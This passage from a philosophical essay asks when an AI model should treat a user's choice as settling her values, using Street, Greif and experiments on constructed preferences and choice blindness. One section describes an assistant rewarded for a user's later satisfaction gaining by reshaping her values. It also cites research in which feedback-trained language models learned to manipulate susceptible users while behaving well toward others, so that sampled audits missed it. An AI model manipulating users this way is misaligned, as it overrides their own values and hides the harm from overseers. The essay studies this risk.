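Greif raises this as a general objection to Street, using the case of Alex, who says "To hell with it!" and lights another cigarette. Greif assumes that we can find out what Alex values either by asking him, since he is normally the authority on the matter, or by watching what he does. Both suggest that he now cares less about his health. But if every apparent violation of a person's values can equally well be a change in them, Street can't say that anyone has misjudged the importance of something he values. People could still be mistaken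 about the facts, as the traveller to Rome was, but that is a much smaller class of errors.

A constructivist can reply that one remark and one cigarette are too little evidence, because valuing something involves lasting dispositions. If Alex still saves for his projects, hides his smoking from his daughter and asks a friend to keep the packet out of reach, he has probably gone against a value he still holds. If he gives up the projects and sees nothing to hide, his values have probably changed. The same applies to Ines's week at home. She might apologise to her supervisor, work late to catch up and say that she shouldn't have gone, or she might start turning down other work and tell her sister that she had got her priorities wrong.

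Greif could answer that Alex's values might have changed for ten minutes and then changed back. That is possible, but it's a strange description of someone whose plans, savings and excuses stayed the same throughout. This reply to Greif relies on a psychological claim about what valuing is, so it doesn't bring in a standard from outside Alex's standpoint. But it leaves some cases unclear. If Ines gives way in one of ten conflicts, she has a policy that she occasionally breaks. If she gives way in the last five, there may be no fact about whether she has a policy she often breaks or a new one. So Greif's objection succeeds in some cases, and an assistant that hears only "To hell with it!" usually can't tell whether it is facing one of them.

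### Experiments on choices and preferences

These accounts differ about what a choice creates, but they all assume that the person makes the choice and can endorse it. Psychologists have found that people's preferences often adapt to their decisions, and that people sometimes endorse decisions they never made.

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked people to choose between two job offers that differed in features such as salary and commuting time. Participants rated how desirable and how important these features were before they saw the offers, and rated them again later. As they moved towards one job, they came to think better of its strengths and mind its weaknesses less. This began before they committed to a choice. When the researchers gave one job an attractive location, people's ratings of unrelated features also shifted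 in that job's favour.

If Ines is like these participants, an assistant that asks about her trade-offs while she is deciding may record a preference that her decision is producing. A friendly message from the laboratory might make her lean towards going, and she might then sincerely report a weight of 0.58 for career. In a 2008 follow-up, *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, the same group and a colleague found that such shifts largely faded after the decision. A shift that fades can't be the lasting new value that the simplest account requires.

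Other arbitrary influences can change the prices people would pay while leaving those prices consistent with each other. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *“Coherent Arbitrariness”*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They asked the students whether they would buy each product for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the highest price they would pay. Students with numbers above the median named prices 57 to 107 per cent higher than the others did. Yet nearly all the students would pay more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better wine than for the lesser one.

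This pattern is much like Williams's scoreboard, where an arbitrary first judgment constrains the later ones. So if Ines's choices are consistent after she decides to go, that is weak evidence that her first choice expressed anything she already valued. But the size of the effect is disputed. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects on the prices people put on ordinary goods and lotteries, so it is risky to assume that any stray number could change someone's values very much.

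Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) studied *choice blindness* in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

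The effect also appears with moral opinions, which matter more than a preference between two strangers' faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a survey that secretly reversed the meaning of two statements they had already rated. When asked to discuss their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first marked. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) found that this kind of false feedback could change people's political views for at least a week.

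Genuine choices also seem to change preferences, though for decades researchers measured this badly. In the usual experiment, people rate some items, choose between two they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise. Chen and Risen (2010) pointed out that this could happen even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are imprecise and the choice reveals which item the person already liked slightly more. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies designed to avoid this problem and still found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

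A Humean constructivist won't reject a value just because a choice produced it. If Ines had no settled view before, she can't have betrayed one, and a value she acquires by choosing can be as much hers as one she acquired in childhood. Choice blindness is more troubling. Suppose an experimenter tricks someone into defending an opinion and she still holds it a year later. On the simplest account, the opinion is now part of her standpoint and gives her reasons, so the experimenter has created reasons for her without her knowledge. Someone acting on her behalf could create reasons for her in the same way.

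### When the assistant can shape the choice

If designers reward an assistant for matching Ines's later choice, or for her satisfaction afterwards, it can succeed either by serving her or by changing her values, even though deferring to that choice seems to respect her. For example, the assistant might try to make her year as good as possible by the values she will have at the end. If it leaves her weight at 0.5, her year is worth 5 points. If it persuades her that only her career matters, going is worth 8 points, because that is Go's career score. If it persuades her to care only about her father, staying is worth 7.

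So the assistant does best by turning Ines into someone who doesn't care about her father, even though every admissible weighting of her present values gives him at least 0.4 of the total. If she had doubled the care scores, staying would be worth 14 to someone who cared only about her father, and the assistant would try to make her abandon her career instead. Her values are the same on both scales, so an arbitrary choice of units would determine which half of them the assistant tried to remove.

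Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their mathematical model, a person's wants can change over time and the AI's actions can affect how they change, whereas the usual methods treat wants as fixed. They show that a system trained as though wants were fixed may be rewarded for changing them in ways the person wouldn't want. They also compare eight definitions of what it could mean to serve someone whose wants change, and each one either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use.

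Ines's present values work better as a limit on what the assistant does than as its goal. If the assistant judged everything by them, it would gain nothing by making her forget her father, but it might also resist changes she would welcome, such as a growing interest in teaching. Her present values also don't settle whether she should go, which was the reason for waiting. They do determine that both her father and her career matter, so the assistant can refuse to undermine either and leave her to weigh one against the other.

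Experiments with language models suggest that the danger is real. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those whose approval they could win that way. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, models could learn to pick them out and behave well towards everyone else, which would make the manipulation hard to find in a random sample of conversations. Because the users were simulated, the result shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often people encounter it.

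In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related harms in 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's Claude. They searched for conversations that could leave people with a distorted picture of reality, value judgments that weren't authentically their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but that can still mean many cases for a popular assistant. Users also tended to rate conversations with more potential for harm more favourably, so training an assistant on those ratings could make the problem worse.

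This study measured the potential for harm within conversations and didn't follow people's values over the following months. The experiments on AI advice described earlier also mostly concern single occasions, so they don't show how far an assistant could shift what someone cares about if she talked to it every day for a year. Ines would be unusually easy to influence, since moving her weight from 0.49 to 0.51 would change which option is better.

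### Which choices should count

An assistant should treat Ines's choice as settling the matter if it meets four conditions:

- *Room*: her standpoint left the question open before she chose.
- *Understanding*: she knew that it was open, and knew what she would give up either way.
- *Independence*: nobody, including the assistant, shaped what she saw or heard in order to get a particular answer.
- *Endurance*: she still stands behind the choice after some time, when she has the alternative clearly in mind.

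Her choice can be independent even if something arbitrary influenced it. When two options are this evenly balanced, a good night's sleep or sunny weather may tip the decision, and a rule that excluded such influences would disqualify nearly every choice of this kind. They differ from an assistant that sends her photographs of the laboratory because they make her more likely to accept, since that assistant is trying to get her to go. An assistant with an accidental bias is harder to classify, because it has no aim but still pushes many people in the same direction. Its developers should look for such a bias and remove it if they find it.

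A person's later choice can settle the matter only if it lasts, because some of the shifts that come with a decision fade. Lasting isn't enough, though, since students can be consistent about prices they based on an arbitrary number, and people can keep opinions they were tricked into holding.

If Ines never replies to the assistant's message, she hasn't chosen. The acceptance stands only as the assistant's default, and the assistant should infer nothing about her values from it. If she answers from the hospital corridor, "Fine, I'll go," the assistant can keep the acceptance in place, but the reply hardly shows that she has the alternative clearly in mind. The assistant should ask again in a few days and list staying first this time, without telling her how well the laboratory has taken the news.

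If her father's illness turned out to be mild and Ines still said she was staying, her choice would fail the first condition, because going is better at every admissible weight. She may have made a mistake, or her values may have changed. The assistant should tell her that the choice doesn't fit what she has said before and ask what she makes of that. If she answers that the diagnosis frightened her and she now sees her father differently, and she says the same a week later, the assistant should update its record, because it has no standing to hold her to her old values.

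Suppose the assistant had accepted the post in binding terms without permission, and after a year abroad Ines is glad that it did. Greif notes that on Street's view, a person's reasons at a given time depend on her standpoint at that time. His example is a man who now regrets having belonged to the Ku Klux Klan. If nothing the man valued back then counted decisively against joining, Greif argues, Street must deny that he had a conclusive reason not to join, however much he regrets it now. That result is uncomfortable for Street, but by the same reasoning Ines's later gladness doesn't excuse the assistant, because it can't show that her values supported the acceptance when the assistant made it. The year abroad may itself have produced the gladness, much as Carlsmith's imagined novel produces contented egoists.

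Finally, suppose Ines reads both versions of the menu, takes a week, and writes, "I'm going. When it's this close, my work comes first, and I'd say the same next time." This meets all four conditions, provided the assistant hasn't been steering her. She has also made a commitment that covers later choices, so the assistant can use weights between 0.5 and 0.6. If she had written only "I'm going", the assistant should treat the post as settled and keep the old range for everything else.

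Her commitment would settle some later conflicts but not others. Suppose that in spring she could spend three weeks at home, losing 5 small units of career and gaining 4.5 of care. The visit is an improvement only if the weight on career is below about 0.47. Her old range did not settle whether to go, but no weight in her new range is that low, so the visit would not be an improvement. If the visit gained 6 units of care instead, it would be an improvement at any weight below about 0.55. Her new range includes weights on both sides of that figure, so the assistant would have to ask her again.
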